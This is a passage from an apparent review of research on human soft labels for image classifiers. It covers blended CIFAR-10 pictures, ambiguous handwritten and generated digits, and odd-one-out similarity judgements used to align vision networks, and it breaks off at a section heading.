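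A blend can also belong to a third class. Mixing a small number with a large one gives a middling number, which in some datasets belongs to a separate class. Sohn and colleagues dropped every blend whose nearest real example belonged to neither ingredient's class. This raised accuracy by more than a percentage point on 24 of 38 datasets and made little difference on the other 14. Their own method instead relabels such blends using a statistical model of each class. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes another method, AdaMixup, in which one network sets the mixing proportion and a second predicts whether the blend falls into another class.

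None of these corrections requires annotators, so human labels would have to outperform both the corrected formulas and the straight line to justify their cost. Collins and colleagues compared human labels only with the straight line and two uninformative controls.

### Four ways to ask about a blend

Collins and colleagues recruited 159 people on Prolific and blended pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set. They published the judgements as a dataset called H-Mix. A different group of people did each of the four tasks.

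| Task | Annotators | Blends | Knew the two classes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step through the blends of a pair to find the 50/50 one | 45 | 11 for each of 249 pairs | Yes |
| Pick the 50/50 blend from a shuffled display | 25 | The same | Yes |
| Estimate the proportion and state confidence | 81 | 2,070 | Yes |
| Give a full soft label | 8 | 100 | No |

In the first task, annotators saw one blend at a time and used two keys to adjust it in steps of 0.1, for example toward horse or toward airplane. The researchers suspected that people would settle near their starting point, so 23 annotators started at a proportion of 0.9 and 22 at 0.1. They also worried that annotators might count key presses to reach the middle. The second task prevented this by showing all eleven blends at once in random order.

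In the third task, which reversed the question, annotators saw a single blend and the names of its two classes, then used one slider to estimate the mixture and another to rate their confidence. The blends covered all 45 pairs of classes, with 46 blends for each pair, and used image proportions of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The median judgement took 8.4 seconds. Each person judged about 60 blends, for an average of between two and three people per blend.

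The last task used the CIFAR-10S form. Annotators knew that each picture was a combination of others but not which classes it contained.

As with CIFAR-10S, all four tasks asked people to predict other people's answers. In the first two, annotators looked for the picture that 100 other crowdworkers would probably call a 50% mixture. In the third, they estimated what others would say and how confident those others would be.

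### Averages and individuals

For a typical pair of pictures, the midpoint people chose was, on average, close to the true 50/50 blend. The starting position had no strong effect. *Human-in-the-loop mixup* (2023), a workshop version of the work, reports that a pair's average choice typically differed by 0.05 to 0.06 between versions of the task, about the same as the spread among annotators who did the same version.

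Many individuals chose a blend other than the middle one. Small departures mean little, because when annotators saw the same pair twice, their choice moved by a median of 0.1, which is one step. Larger departures were common but rarely consistent across versions. The average choice was at least 0.15 from the middle in at least one version for 101 of the 249 pairs, but in every version for only nine. Each version had only about three annotators per pair, so one odd answer could shift an average by that much.

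The estimated proportions follow a rough S-shaped curve when plotted against the true ones. Collins and colleagues connect this with categorical perception, the tendency to notice a change across the boundary between two categories more than an equal change within one category. Psychologists have found it for vowels, faces and three-dimensional shapes by asking people to judge a series of intermediate examples. With blends, a step from 50% to 60% cat should therefore seem larger than a step from 80% to 90%.

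The curve passes through the middle, so annotators as a group judged 50/50 blends to be about 50% of each picture. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because which picture counts as the first is largely arbitrary, and blends dominated by their first picture tend to cancel those dominated by their second. Estimates for individual blends varied widely around the curve. Annotators judged one 50/50 blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and a 50/50 blend of an automobile and a bird to be 87% automobile. They judged a blend of 25% dog and 75% airplane to be 42% dog, although categorical perception should have pushed the estimate down.

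Such cases probably arise because averaging the pixels of two pictures does not make them equally visible. A dark bird against a pale sky may still stand out at half strength, while a grey cat on a grey sofa almost disappears. If so, the 99% describes those two photographs and is weak evidence about birds and cats in general.

Average confidence was 0.79 when one picture made up 90% of the blend, 0.72 at 75% and 0.63 at 50%. The standard deviations between people were 0.17 to 0.20, larger than the 0.16 drop in average confidence from the 90% blends to the 50% blends. Confidence was also lower when CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed about both original pictures, but the gaps between the estimated and true proportions were not significantly larger for these blends.

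The soft labels from the eight annotators who did not know the classes put, on average, 38.3% of the probability on classes that were not in the blend. Some of this comes from how the form handles unassigned points. If an annotator enters 50 for "horse" and 20 for "ship", the remaining 30 points go to every class not ruled out, so vague doubt and a clear impression of a deer both count towards the 38.3%. Annotators in the larger tasks could not report seeing any other class, because they were told the two classes and could answer only with a mixture of those.

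### Perception, noise and carelessness

If one annotator calls a blend 90% bird and another calls it 50% bird, two or three answers per blend are too few to tell whether they saw it differently or one of them made a mistake. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that differences in perception, noise and malicious answers could all have contributed to such disagreement.

Each participant saw two blends again at the end of the session. Between the two showings, estimated proportions changed by a median of 0.03 and confidence by 0.05, so random clicking cannot have been common. The repeats do less to rule out consistent carelessness, because someone who puts every slider near the middle will also give similar answers both times. Another limitation is that both showings came within one sitting, as with CIFAR-10S.

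The question's wording may also have influenced the answers. Annotators estimated what other people would say was "used to make" the picture. Someone who saw only a bird, but had just read that the picture also contained a cat, might reasonably move the slider some way towards "cat". That answer would reflect reasoning about how the picture was made as well as how it looked.

Some individual results are still fairly secure. An average of 99% bird means that no one answered below 98% if two people responded, or below 97% if three did. The order of the two class names varied between annotators, so a habit of dragging the slider to one side is unlikely to explain the result. The 42% for the dog and airplane blend could more easily have come from a single odd answer.

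To separate the causes, researchers would need perhaps ten annotators per blend and a second session some days later. They could use blends that were 98% one picture as attention checks, and ask some people what they see and others what they expect the crowd to say.

### Training on the answers

Collins and colleagues trained two types of network on 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and the 2,070 blends, changing only the labels on the blends. They scored the networks' predictions for 3,000 ordinary pictures against the CIFAR-10H votes. The table shows averages over both network types and five runs of each, with 95% confidence intervals for the loss.

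| Labels on the blends | Loss | Loss after a one-step attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blends | 2.02 ± 0.12 | 13.12 | 0.28 |
| Random labels | 2.11 ± 0.13 | 12.81 | 0.24 |
| Equal probability for all ten classes | 2.16 ± 0.14 | 12.71 | 0.25 |
| Mixup formula | 1.65 ± 0.11 | 10.62 | 0.23 |
| Average human proportion | 1.78 ± 0.12 | 11.69 | 0.24 |
| Average human proportion, softened by confidence | 1.48 ± 0.06 | 8.89 | 0.19 |

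Replacing the formula's proportions with people's raised the loss from 1.65 to 1.78. The intervals overlap, so human labels may not be worse, but there is no sign that they are better. Collins and colleagues highlight this result because an improvement might have been expected from earlier work on human labels. They suggest it could reflect a U-shaped relationship, found by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, between how closely a model matches human judgements and how well it performs on new examples.

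A simpler explanation is that many of the human labels are harder, meaning that they put more of the probability on one class. The formula gives a 50/50 blend of a bird and a cat the label (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693. The label (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.056 and trains the network to be almost certain. These networks were already badly overconfident. Without blends, their loss was 2.02, not much better than the 2.30 of uniform guessing. Labels based on two or three people are also noisy, which will not have helped.

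Softening the human labels according to stated confidence lowered the loss to 1.48, a large improvement on 1.78. The interval for this result barely overlaps mixup's. Training on each annotator's softened label separately gave 1.44 ± 0.11, which is not clearly different from the result of averaging the labels first.

### The missing control

The supplement to *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* explains how confidence became softness. If ω is the average confidence for a blend, the amount of smoothing is

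s = 50 × 0.0001^ω

Additive smoothing adds this amount, s, to every class and then rescales the label to sum to 1. For a blend with the average confidence of 0.63, s is 0.15. Over ten classes, that adds 1.5 to the original total of 1, so about 60% of the final label is spread evenly over all classes. A human label of (0.5, 0.5) for bird and cat becomes 0.26 for each, with 0.06 for each of the other eight classes. The evenly spread share falls to 40% at a confidence of 0.72 and 26% at 0.79. Standard label smoothing typically uses about 10%.

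The labels in the last row of the table therefore differ from the formula's in three ways. Their proportions come from people, they give much more probability to classes outside the blend, and that probability varies with stated confidence. Collins and colleagues did not test the formula's own labels softened to the same degree, so the fall from 1.65 to 1.48 cannot show that human confidence helped. A program might have done as well by adding the same smoothing to every mixup label.

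The comparison also favours the softened labels because the researchers tuned them. They chose the constants 50 and 0.0001 from 30 combinations by testing on a separate set of ordinary pictures. This is a legitimate way to choose the constants, but the researchers did not tune the plain mixup labels.

The table doesn't show how well a softened mixup label, which would combine softness with information about the ingredients, would perform. The row with equal probability for all classes tests only softness. Those labels are as soft as possible and gave no improvement in loss, which shows that softness is not enough without information about the ingredients. The same label did lower the loss on the ambiguous photographs in the CIFAR-10S experiment. The network can probably tell double exposures from ordinary photographs, and so learns to be unsure only about double exposures.

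Three further runs could settle most of this:

1. Give the formula's labels a fixed amount of smoothing, equal to the average amount in the human condition.
2. Give them smoothing that depends only on the proportion, using the average confidences of 0.79, 0.72 and 0.63.
3. Keep the human labels but shuffle the confidence scores among blends with the same proportion.

If the first run matched 1.48, a constant could have supplied everything the annotators added. If only the second run matched it, people would have contributed three useful numbers, which a few dozen annotators could have provided in an afternoon. Collecting confidence scores for individual blends would be worthwhile only if shuffling those scores made the network perform worse.

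The published evidence leans towards the simpler explanations. With ordinary photographs, one soft label per class gave most of the gain on new pictures. Plain smoothing can also compete with mixup when labels are scarce. *CalibrateMix* (2025) trained classifiers on a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. With the fewest CIFAR-10 labels, calibration error was 4.1% with smoothing and 5.3% with random mixup. With the most labels, it was 2.7% with smoothing and 1.7% with random mixup. In their conference slides, Collins and colleagues say only that human relabelling "has potential to possibly improve performance", which is a fair description of the result.

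### From 2,070 blends to any number

Mixup normally creates new blends throughout training, so 100 passes through 7,000 pictures produce about 700,000 blends. At 8.4 seconds per judgement and two judgements per blend, annotators would need around 3,300 hours to label the blends for that one run.

Collins and colleagues therefore used the H-Mix answers to build a new formula. For each of the 45 class pairs, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the estimated proportions. During training, the program draws an image proportion as usual, then uses the curve for the two classes to convert it into a label proportion. This allows a small set of human answers to label an unlimited number of blends.

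The curves made no measurable difference. The loss was 1.16 ± 0.08 with them and 1.15 ± 0.08 with ordinary mixup, and calibration error was 0.10 with both. Collins and colleagues write that robustness to attacks increased, but the loss after an attack fell only from 7.46 to 7.32, and each figure had an uncertainty of more than 2.

Ordinary mixup with unlimited blends also did much better than any set of labels on the fixed 2,070 blends, including the best human labels at 1.44. For this network and this amount of data, a constant supply of new blends, labelled by the formula at no cost, helped more than human judgements on a limited set.

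More accurate curves might still help, since these are based on little data. The 46 blends for each class pair are spread over five proportions, so each point on a curve is based on roughly nine to twelve blends. If estimates for different blends at the same proportion have a standard deviation of 0.25, which is plausible when a 50/50 blend can come out as 99/1, the average of nine has a standard error of about 0.08. Pooling all 2,070 blends is still enough to establish the general S-shape, and the curve for a single pair might show that one class strongly dominates the other, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether the curve for cats and dogs is steeper than the one for cats and deer. In a few pairs, the average estimate for a class fell as its true share rose, which Collins and colleagues attribute partly to noise and the occasional unusual picture.

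More blends per pair would make the curves more precise, but a curve for a class pair still gives the same label to every bird and cat blend mixed in the same proportion. The label leaves out whether one particular bird hides one particular cat. It also leaves out the annotators' confidence, which was the only human addition that came with a lower loss. To keep both, a labelling rule would have to take the blended picture as input, for example through a model trained to predict people's answers.

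## Ambiguous digits: separating corrected labels from soft labels

Collecting many judgements of the same picture can correct its label, if most annotators reject the original, or soften it, if they disagree with each other. The gains that Peterson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 could have come from either change. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh isolated the effect of softness by comparing soft labels with majority labels, but they did not measure the value of the corrections.

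Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, measured the effects of relabelling and softness separately. They trained the same networks on the original labels, on new majority labels, and on the soft labels from which those majorities came. Comparing the results for the original and majority labels shows the effect of relabelling. The majority and soft labels have the same most probable answer, so the difference between their results shows the effect of softness.

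### Handwritten digits and generated ones

Half of the experiment uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. The other half uses artificial digits designed to be ambiguous, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021). The program that makes them uses a network that can turn an image of a digit into a short list of numbers and back into an image. The program combines the lists for two different digits and converts the result into a new image. This usually produces a single shape with features of both digits, whereas Mixup superimposes two pictures.

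A group of networks trained on ordinary MNIST labels the generated digits. These synthetic labels are soft and, unlike those from mixup's formula, depend on how the networks classify the finished image.

Most MNIST digits are too easy to produce any disagreement. Pavlovic and colleagues therefore trained a simple network briefly on each collection and sorted the images into easy, ambiguous and hard by how much probability the network gave the original label and how much that probability fluctuated. They drew about 3,000 handwritten and 2,500 generated digits from all three groups. A digit counted as hard if the network consistently gave its original label a low probability, which also tends to happen when the label is wrong. The sample should therefore contain a higher proportion of labelling errors than the full collections.

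### Yes, no or unsure

The researchers recruited annotators on Prolific from France, Germany and the United States. Each image received three to ten judgements, with an average of six. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, and could answer "yes" more than once. The task included three clear digits as attention checks, and the researchers discarded all answers from anyone who got any of them wrong.

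CIFAR-10S annotators were asked to type probabilities. One argument for using buttons instead is that people use numbers differently. Pavlovic and colleagues cite work by Klayman and colleagues showing that overconfidence depends on the form of the question, the subject and the person, so one annotator's 70% may not mean the same as another's. With an "unsure" button, annotators only judge whether a reading is possible. They still differ in how much doubt they need before they click it, and Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such differences.

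Survey research supports asking about each digit separately. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, explain that people who are told to tick everything that applies often pick the first one or two reasonable options and may not look at the rest. An annotator who did this with an ambiguous digit would miss the second reading, which is the information the researchers wanted. Pew Research Center's *Forced-choice questions yield more accurate data than select-all-that-apply lists* reports that more people endorse each option when a survey asks about it separately.

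Some of the extra endorsements are not real, because some people tend to say "yes" to any yes-or-no question. The question format may also matter less than the layout. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* found no difference in selection rates when both kinds of question appeared as grids. There is little sign that annotators use options like the "unsure" button to avoid thinking. In one labelling experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, fewer than 3% of those offered a "don't know" option chose it.

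Turning the answers into a soft label requires a weight for "unsure". Suppose an annotator answers "yes" for 7, "unsure" for 1 and "no" for everything else. Pavlovic and colleagues tried two rules:

- If "unsure" counts as much as "yes", 7 and 1 each get a probability of 0.5.
- If "unsure" counts half as much, the weights are 1 and 0.5. Dividing them by their total of 1.5 gives 0.67 for 7 and 0.33 for 1.

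An annotator who answers "no" ten times puts all the probability on an eleventh class, for images that show no digit. The researchers then average the annotators' labels for each image. The choice between the two rules hardly matters, since the entropies of the resulting labels correlate above 0.99 across images and networks trained on either set perform about equally well. The results below use the half weight.

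Both rules lose an annotator's doubt when it concerns only one digit. If an annotator is "unsure" about 7 and rejects every other digit, the only weight is 0.5, and dividing it by itself gives 7 a probability of 1, just as a confident "yes" would. Pavlovic and colleagues record this doubt in a separate score, the share of annotators who clicked "unsure" at least once for an image.

### Relabelling and softness

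The new majority label differed from the original for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the generated ones. The table shows how the new labels affected accuracy, averaged over three small networks and measured against the new majority labels. A digit is "disputed" if the annotators' averaged label gives probability to more than one class.

| Test digits | Accuracy with original training labels | Change from relabelling (points) | Further change from softness (points) |
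|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, agreed | 87.9% | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, disputed | 64.7% | +0.4 | +2.9 |
| Generated, agreed | 74.1% | +12.6 | +5.7 |
| Generated, disputed | 55.1% | +2.2 | +5.1 |

Correcting the training labels made no clear difference for handwritten digits, which is unsurprising because only 3% of the labels changed. Making the labels soft helped a little. The gain on digits that people disagreed on was statistically significant for two of the three networks, while the gain on digits they agreed on was small compared with the variation between training runs.

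Relabelling mattered far more for the generated digits, especially those on which people agreed. In these images, everyone might see a 4, for example, but the synthetic label often puts more weight on another digit. On disputed digits, using soft labels contributed more than relabelling.

The effects of correcting and softening labels are harder to separate for generated digits than for handwritten ones. MNIST's original labels are hard, so replacing them with majority labels changes only the assigned digit. The synthetic labels are soft, so replacing them with majority labels both corrects and hardens them. If hardening lowers accuracy, the figures of 12.6 and 2.2 understate the benefit of correction. Training on hard versions of the synthetic labels would have shown by how much.

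Softness may also contribute less than the last column suggests. Pavlovic and colleagues did not test majority labels with ordinary label smoothing, which produced some of the benefit of human soft labels on CIFAR-10 and might do the same here.

Correcting the test labels can also raise a score without changing the network. LeNet, a small image network and the best of the three, got 72.5% of the disputed handwritten digits right when trained and tested on the original labels. When trained on human soft labels and tested on human majority labels, it got 76.6%. Of this 4.1-point gain, 1.4 points come from the new test labels and 2.9 from using soft rather than hard training labels, while correcting the training labels reduces it by 0.2. Comparing only the two scores would therefore overstate the benefit of training on soft labels by about half.

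### Doubt in the right places

The changes had a larger effect on the predicted probabilities. The table gives LeNet's KL divergence from the annotators' soft labels on disputed digits (lower is better).

| Training labels | Handwritten | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Original (synthetic for generated digits) | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| Human majority | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Human soft | 0.67 | 0.48 |

On handwritten digits, relabelling accounts for about a third of the improvement in KL divergence, even though it did not improve accuracy. KL divergence penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the network gives a probability of 0.001 to a digit that every annotator chose, the divergence for that image is 6.9. Correcting a few labels can therefore lower the average substantially without changing many of the network's top predictions.

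On generated digits, hard labels from people did better than soft labels from networks (0.91 versus 1.61). The networks' labels did spread probability across digits, but often for the wrong images or with the most probability on the wrong digit. On digits that annotators agreed about, LeNet's KL divergence was almost the same with human soft labels as with majority labels, as expected, because the two are identical when annotators agree.

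Pavlovic and colleagues also checked whether the networks were less confident about images that more annotators had marked "unsure", so a strong negative correlation is the desired result. For LeNet on generated digits, the rank correlation between the network's confidence and the share of unsure annotators was −0.68 after training on soft labels, −0.44 on majority labels and −0.09 on synthetic labels.

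These correlations probably overstate how well the networks would predict annotators' doubt about new digits. The confidence figures come from the last five passes of training and cover the digits the networks trained on, so the networks had already seen soft labels that reflected much of that doubt.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on new images. Wei and colleagues generated nearly 20,000 digits designed to make networks uncertain or to make two networks disagree, and analysed answers from 246 people, with about six answers per image. Training on these answers raised the correlation between one network's entropy and the annotators' entropy from 0.08 to 0.74 on images kept out of training. A network can therefore learn which unfamiliar digits people will disagree about. Wei and colleagues did not train a network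 on majority labels for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this improvement depends on soft labels.

### The same predictions with a different answer key

For the generated digits, the test labels decide which network looks better. Here is LeNet's accuracy on the disputed ones.

| Training labels | Tested against synthetic labels | Tested against human majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 88.0% | 56.3% |
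| Human majority | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| Human soft | 59.4% | 65.1% |

The network trained on synthetic labels leads by almost 29 points when scored against synthetic labels, but trails the network trained on human soft labels by almost nine points when scored against human labels. Within each row, the images and the network's predictions are the same, and only the answers counted as correct differ.

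Some reversal was almost inevitable because the synthetic and human labels favour the same digit for only about 67% of the generated images. A network that reproduced every synthetic label would therefore score only about 67% against the human labels. A developer who both trained and tested on synthetic labels would see a score of 88% and no sign of this disagreement.

The 88% also does not show that the synthetic labels are better. They came from networks trained to recognise digits, so another such network can learn to imitate them fairly easily. Human answers on disputed images are harder to predict, partly because the majority answer can change from one group of six people to another. If 60% of the population would read an image as a 1 and 40% as a 7, a random group of six will favour 7 about 18% of the time and split evenly about 28% of the time, so even an ideal network could not score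 100% against such labels.

This poor result applies to one set of synthetic labels, and Pavlovic and colleagues do not claim that it holds for others. Better ways of generating labels might come closer to human judgement. The researchers used small networks and simple images to isolate the effect of the labels, and they caution against expecting the same results for complex photographs, medical images or language. When they repeated part of the analysis on CIFAR-10S, soft labels again made the networks' confidence more consistent between training runs than majority labels did.

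### A 7 that looks like a 1

Nobody wrote the generated digits, so they have no intended answer, but a handwritten digit does. Suppose someone writes a 7 with such a short bar that most viewers read it as a 1. The label "7" correctly records what the writer meant, so changing it to "1" is a correction only if the label should record what most people see.

MNIST's original labels are closer to the writer's intention. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) reports that the digits come from forms on which each writer had to enter 13 versions of every digit, so the form is good evidence of what a mark was meant to be. But NIST, the US standards agency that published the collection, describes its labels as "hand checked", so viewers' judgements may have influenced them too.

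The better label depends on the task. A machine that reads cheques should recover the amount the writer intended, while a program that warns people about illegible handwriting should predict what readers will see. *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) argues that for ambiguous items the distribution of annotators' answers is itself the ground truth. That view suits the handwriting program, but for the cheque reader the right answer does not depend on the annotators.

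Relabelling could make the cheque reader worse. If 100 marks look alike but their writers meant 90 as 1s and ten as 7s, a network trained on the intended digits learns to give 7 a probability of about 10%. If most viewers read each mark as a 1 and researchers relabel them all as 1s, the network learns that such a mark is never a 7. Soft labels preserve some of the uncertainty, but the share of viewers who see a 7 may not match the share of writers who meant one.

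The handwritten digits are consistent with this, although the differences are small. When Pavlovic and colleagues scored the three networks against MNIST's original labels, average accuracy on disputed digits was 62.3% after training on those labels, 61.4% with human majority labels and 64.3% with human soft labels. Soft labels did best whichever labels the researchers scored against, so the choice of scoring labels matters much less here than for the generated digits.

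Viewers can also differ in consistent ways. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited participants in three countries because they suspected that people there might write and read 1s and 7s differently, but they found no notable regional differences. Individuals do seem to differ. When Wei and colleagues adjusted a network to each participant's own answers, it predicted that person's later judgements better for 241 of the 246 participants, by about five percentage points on average.

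The gap between intention and perception can be much wider in language. *iSarcasm* (2019) asked people to label their own tweets, then had three annotators label each tweet. The majority vote missed 30% of the tweets meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets it labelled sarcastic were not meant that way. More votes would give a more precise estimate of how sarcastic a tweet seems, but would not reveal what its author meant.

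Human annotators are not necessarily better than models at labelling intention. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. The researchers then compared labels from other people and from five language models with the writers' own, using a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added emotions. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The language models scored 0.40, so their labels were better for this target, though still not good.

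## Similarity judgements as targets for image models

Labels for photographs, blends and digits come from a fixed list of classes. Annotators can also compare pictures, by picking the odd one out of three or by choosing which of two looks more like a third. These comparisons don't include class names, so a network can't learn from them what a cat is. Researchers use them to change how a network arranges pictures internally, hoping that a more human arrangement will also help with tasks the annotators never saw.

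Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried this on a large scale in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, using a method called AligNet. Google DeepMind (2025) announced its publication in *Nature*. The method made networks' outputs match human judgements much more often. It also improved their results on ordinary vision tests, though much of that gain did not depend on the human choices.

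### From a choice to a loss

An image network converts each picture into a long list of numbers, called the picture's representation. Two pictures count as similar if their lists are similar. One common measure of this similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds up the results.

Take a grey cat, a brown dog and a grey truck. Suppose the network's similarity is 1 for the cat and dog, 2 for the cat and truck, and 0 for the dog and truck. To turn these into probabilities, raise e to the power of each similarity and divide by the total:

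q(cat and dog) = e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.245

The network gives the cat and dog a probability of 0.245, the cat and truck 0.665, and the dog and truck 0.090, so its odd one out is the dog. If an annotator picks the truck instead, the cat and dog are the target pair, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.245 = 1.41. The slope for each similarity is again the prediction minus the target: −0.755 for the cat and dog, +0.665 for the cat and truck, and +0.090 for the dog and truck. The next training step therefore moves the cat and dog closer together and the truck away from both. If eight people in ten picked the truck and two picked the dog, the soft target would be (0.8, 0.2, 0). The first two slopes would then be smaller but keep their signs, and the third would be unchanged.

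The other kind of question shows a reference picture and asks which of two alternatives is more like it. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, turned these answers into a loss on distances:

loss = max(0, 0.05 − (d_rejected − d_chosen))

Here d is the distance between an alternative and the reference, measured by the angle between their representations. If d is 0.32 for the chosen picture and 0.30 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.07. The loss falls to zero once the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05, and the triplet then no longer affects training.

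### How often people agree

AligNet starts from THINGS, a public collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about 1,854 objects, each shown in one photograph. Because people often disagree about which object is the odd one out, Muttenthaler and colleagues put the ceiling for predicting these choices at 66.67%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The researchers also collected a new test set, Levels, from 473 people on Prolific. Five people judged each triplet. The researchers dropped anyone who got two or more of 16 easy triplets wrong, then measured how often each person's choice matched the majority of the other four.

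| Pictures in the triplet | Match with the other four | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 3.25 s |
| All from one category | 65.9% | 3.07 s |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 2.04 s |

People also took longer on the triplets they disagreed about (correlations between 0.33 and 0.44). Rushed clicking would tend to produce the opposite pattern, so much of the disagreement probably comes from triplets that are hard to decide.

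Muttenthaler and colleagues call these match rates a noise ceiling, but their own model exceeded them. If every triplet split people 70/20/10, one person would match the majority of four others about 62% of the time, close to the measured figure for three different categories. A model that always gave the most popular answer would match the majority of five about 88% of the time, because its answers would not be affected by lapses or personal quirks. Real triplets vary in how evenly they split people, so the true limit could be well below 88%. Scoring above 62% shows only that a model predicts the crowd better than a typical member does.

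Fu and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed disagreement from their data. They generated 100,000 triplets with an image generator, each showing three versions of the same kind of thing, and put them through ten rounds of voting on Mechanical Turk. They kept a triplet only while its votes were unanimous. They also discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who failed an attention check. The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, has 20,019 triplets with at least six unanimous votes each and an average of seven.

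Seven unanimous votes do not guarantee that everyone would agree. If 80% of people favour one picture, there is a 21% chance that seven of them all choose the same one. But the filter removes most contested triplets, which is why the best DreamSim model could match 96.2% of the choices in NIGHTS. That figure can't be compared with 62% on THINGS, where the contested triplets are still in the data and there are three options instead of two.

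### From human choices to synthetic ones

THINGS is large, but its 1,854 photographs are few by the standards of image training, and its 4.7 million choices cover less than half a percent of the billion or so possible triplets. AligNet therefore uses the human choices to build a model that can generate more:

1. Most triplets in THINGS have only one answer, so there are no vote shares to use as soft labels. The researchers fitted a statistical model to all the choices together, which gives each object a position and a degree of uncertainty, and used it to estimate how people would split on each triplet.
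2. They took SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on pictures with captions, as the teacher. They left the network itself unchanged and fitted a linear map on top of its representations, so that the resulting similarities matched the estimated splits. A penalty kept the map from disturbing the teacher's existing arrangement too much. The teacher's agreement with human choices in THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
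3. They grouped the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, into clusters according to the teacher's new similarities. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave each triplet a soft label.
4. They trained other networks, the students, to reproduce those soft labels, with a penalty for moving far from their original settings.

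No annotator judged any of the ten million triplets that the students trained on. The human contribution is the linear map, a set of about 1.3 million numbers fitted to people's choices. This map influenced both the clusters and the soft labels. The photographs and most of the teacher's ability to recognise images came from elsewhere. The S-shaped curves for blended images were a much simpler version of the same idea.

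The map also describes an average person, and Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) examines individual differences using models that predict brain responses to pictures. THINGS has an average of about 380 choices per person, although crowd annotators usually contribute very unequal amounts. Personal similarity maps may be feasible with that much data, because Wei and colleagues had only somewhat more, about 480 answers per person for ambiguous digits, and adjusting a network to each participant improved its predictions.

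### Agreement with people after training

The researchers also trained students on labels from the same teacher without the linear map, to find out what the human choices added. This is a good control because those students got the same kind of training without the human similarity judgements. The table shows how often three networks matched the majority choice in Levels. ViT-B learned from ImageNet's category labels, DINOv2 from pictures alone, and SigLIP from pictures with captions.

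| Network and triplets | Original | Teacher without human choices | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, three categories | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2, three categories | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, three categories | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B, one category | 46.0% | 57.0% | 60.0% |
| DINOv2, one category | 57.7% | 55.3% | 62.2% |
| SigLIP, one category | 53.4% | 57.4% | 60.9% |

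With three different categories, the human choices added 12 to 19 percentage points. Within a single category they added 3 to 7, which makes sense because THINGS has only one photograph of each object and so provides little information about how one dog differs from another.

The ten million synthetic labels were not always necessary. When the researchers fitted a linear map directly to SigLIP's own representations, it scored 68.2% on three-category triplets, almost the same as with AligNet. The same method scored only 41.0% with ViT-B. A network that already separates the relevant features needs only a modest number of human answers to reweight them. ViT-B apparently had to learn some of those features from the teacher.

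AligNet also made the networks' uncertainty match more closely how long people took to respond. On three-category triplets, the correlation between a network's entropy and people's response times was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards.

In a further check, 49 people rated the 200 pairs of pictures whose similarity differed most between an AligNet student and a student of the unmodified teacher. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that were more similar according to the AligNet student. However, they had been instructed to judge content and ignore superficial visual features. If they had been asked which pictures look most alike, their ratings might have matched the other student more often, since it seemed to separate pictures by colour and style.

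### Gains on ordinary vision tests

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested the networks on tasks unrelated to odd-one-out judgements. In one-shot classification, a simple classifier uses the network's representations to learn each class from a single labelled example. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at distinguishing pet breeds. Networks also got better at recognising members of a class that differed from those they had learned it from, such as identifying poodles as dogs after learning "dog" from Dalmatians. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that image models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

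In the same control, students of the teacher without human choices still got most of the improvement in one-shot accuracy, so the human choices account for only part of it. Adding them raised accuracy further in 80 of 110 combinations, a small but statistically significant advantage. Most of the benefit came from copying a strong teacher on well-chosen triplets. Triplets drawn at random worked consistently worse than triplets drawn from clusters.

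When the researchers skipped the teacher and trained two students directly on the human choices in THINGS, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet nearly always fell below that of the original network, whatever settings they tried. Even on new triplets from THINGS, these students matched people less often than the AligNet students did. The researchers suspect overfitting, which is plausible with only 1,854 photographs. The results show that millions of human choices can be a poor training set if they cover too few images. They don't show that synthetic labels are better than human ones for the same pictures, because the two methods also differed in how they drew triplets and in whether the labels were soft.

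### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

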